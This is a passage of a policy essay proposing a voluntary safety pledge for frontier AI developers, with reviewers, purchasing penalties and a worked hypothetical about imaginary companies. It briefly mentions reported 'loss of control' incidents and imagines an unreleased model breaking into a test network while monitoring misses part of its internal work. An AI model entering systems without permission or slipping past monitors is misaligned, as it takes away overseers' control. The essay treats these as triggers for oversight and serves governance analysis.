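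That trust depends on who the reviewers are. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Assigning reviewers and paying them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove most of this problem, though many qualified reviewers would still know people at the companies.

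### What a failing company could lose

None of the joint pledges includes a penalty for breaking it. A government could add one by refusing to buy a company's models until the company complies. This would require control only over the government's own spending, not power over the developer. Banks and hospitals could put a similar condition in their contracts, as long as each decided separately.

Bello suggests that India and other emerging economies use their combined markets to demand that foreign developers provide safety documents and testing before release. India alone has 900 million consumers. Keeping a model out of a market that size would hurt its developer far more than losing a few government contracts, but excluding it would usually require a law.

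The objection is that these penalties also hurt the buyer. A health service that gives up the best model may get worse diagnoses, and a government that excludes an American developer may annoy the US government. Penalties should therefore be temporary and depend on a reviewer's finding, so that a minister does not have to decide when to start a dispute.

Companies that break existing laws already face greater consequences. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

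### Who should be in the room

A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all the most capable models, so a small group of states could in principle cover most of the frontier. But those two countries, the essential members, are reluctant. In November, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb the country's AI development. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on safety.

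The US and Chinese governments will still accept narrow limits. VOA reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary reported the agreement, which did not appear in any written statement. The agreement suggests that the two countries can agree on a specific danger more easily than on general regulation.

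A small group is a better place than a universal forum to set duties for frontier developers. A universal forum has more legitimacy, but every country can weaken the text, and most participants have no frontier developer to restrain. The strongest objection to a small group is that it leaves out people who would suffer from an accident, and they deserve more than a record of its meetings. They could see the reviewers' reports, and their governments could join in refusing to buy from companies that fail the review. This would also give the group more influence, since most of the world's customers live outside the United States and China.

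The EU, Britain, Japan and India could start without the American government by offering the same pledge to every developer that sells to them. They would have less influence than if it took part, but they are important customers.

### A pledge written out in full

The pledge below combines these remedies. "Institutes" means the government testing bodies of the participating countries. The numbers are illustrative, and officials would have to adjust them with experience.

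| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | A company that has trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has signed this pledge with a participating government. |
| Duty | The company will run the institutes' tests every month on its most capable model, including models in training. After a trigger, it will not release that model, expand its use or use it to build other models until the reviewer finds that the safeguards meet the institutes' published minimum. |
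| Trigger | The model reaches a level on the institutes' list or enters an outside computer system without permission, or the company begins a training run three times as large as any it has done before. |
| Evidence | Test results, training records, incident logs and staff interviews, which the reviewer examines on the company's premises. The reviewer publishes the dates, the verdict and the reasons. The company may remove only details that would help an attacker or reveal its training methods, and the reviewer may publicly dispute a removal. |
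| Reviewer | An organisation that the institutes choose and pay from a common fund, and that owns no part of the company. |
| Deadline | The company reports a trigger within 3 days. The reviewer publishes a verdict within 45 days of the report. If it does not, the company may resume, unless the reviewer has stated that the company withheld evidence. |
| Consequence | If the reviewer finds a breach, the participating governments stop buying the company's AI services for six months. They buy frontier AI only from companies that have signed. |
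| Condition | The pledge takes effect when the governments confirm that four of the five companies with the largest training runs have signed. It ends for a company when a law with equivalent duties applies to it. |

A company would have to stop only if its own model failed a test, so its failure would not hold back another company's product. The weakest part legally is the condition that makes each company's duty depend on its rivals signing. Governments would count the signatures, but a careful lawyer would still ask the Justice Department first.

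Suppose Corvane and Telmark, the imaginary developers from earlier sections, sign with two others. A fifth large developer, Pellam, refuses. The pledge takes effect.

Corvane complies. On 3 March, its unreleased model breaks into the institutes' test network. Corvane reports the break-in on 5 March and stops using the model to write code for the next one. The reviewer finds that Corvane's monitoring misses some of the model's internal work. Corvane fixes the gap, and on 17 April the reviewer publishes a verdict that the safeguards now meet the minimum. Corvane has lost a little over six weeks on one model, and anyone can check the dates.

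Telmark's model passes the same test on the same day, but Telmark keeps using it and doesn't report the result until 30 April. The reviewer reads the test log and finds the March date. Telmark can argue that it was double-checking the result, but the report was due on 6 March, so this is a breach and the governments stop buying. That may not deter Telmark if governments provide 2% of its revenue, because eight weeks of faster development may be worth more than the contracts. If Telmark had skipped the March test, the gap in the log would also be a breach. A forged log would be much harder to detect, and the reviewer might need help from a member of Telmark's staff.

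Pellam never joined, so it reports nothing and no reviewer visits. It loses any sales to the participating governments, but it may win customers in March while Corvane is waiting. If it publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, the purchasing ban hardly matters. The pledge can work without Pellam, but a second refusal would have kept it from taking effect.

### Would any voluntary design be enough?

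Pellam argues against voluntary designs on the grounds that a pledge can put companies that stay out at a disadvantage, but only a law can impose duties on a company that refuses to sign. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, especially when the company proposing a slowdown is ahead of its competitors. Felstead recalls that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked every lab to pause training for six months, and none did.

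Companies can also satisfy a reviewer without becoming safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He also quotes Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei now wants legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, the pace of development, and limits on using AI to improve AI.

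Binding rules may come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) worries that AI could be transformed in the several years it can take Congress to act. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, but Trump can veto it. California's frontier AI law took effect almost two years after the state's first frontier AI bill was introduced. If Congress started in January 2027 and took as long, federal rules would apply in December 2028.

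They could also be worse than a good pledge. Established companies can afford audits that a newcomer cannot, and The American Conservative argues that regulated pacing would create a cartel around Anthropic and its largest rivals. The danger to newcomers is smaller if the duties apply only to the largest training runs, but incumbents would lobby over where to set that threshold, and a legislature might set it badly and take years to correct it.

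Delay is the strongest objection, but it applies to pledges too. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 have until the end of January to write minimum standards for their own controls, and the institutes would need longer to agree on common ones. Governments could work on the pledge and a law at the same time, since the two would need most of the same tests and reviewers. The pledge would still be in place if Congress failed to act, and if Congress passed a law, its enforcers would already have practised on companies that volunteered.
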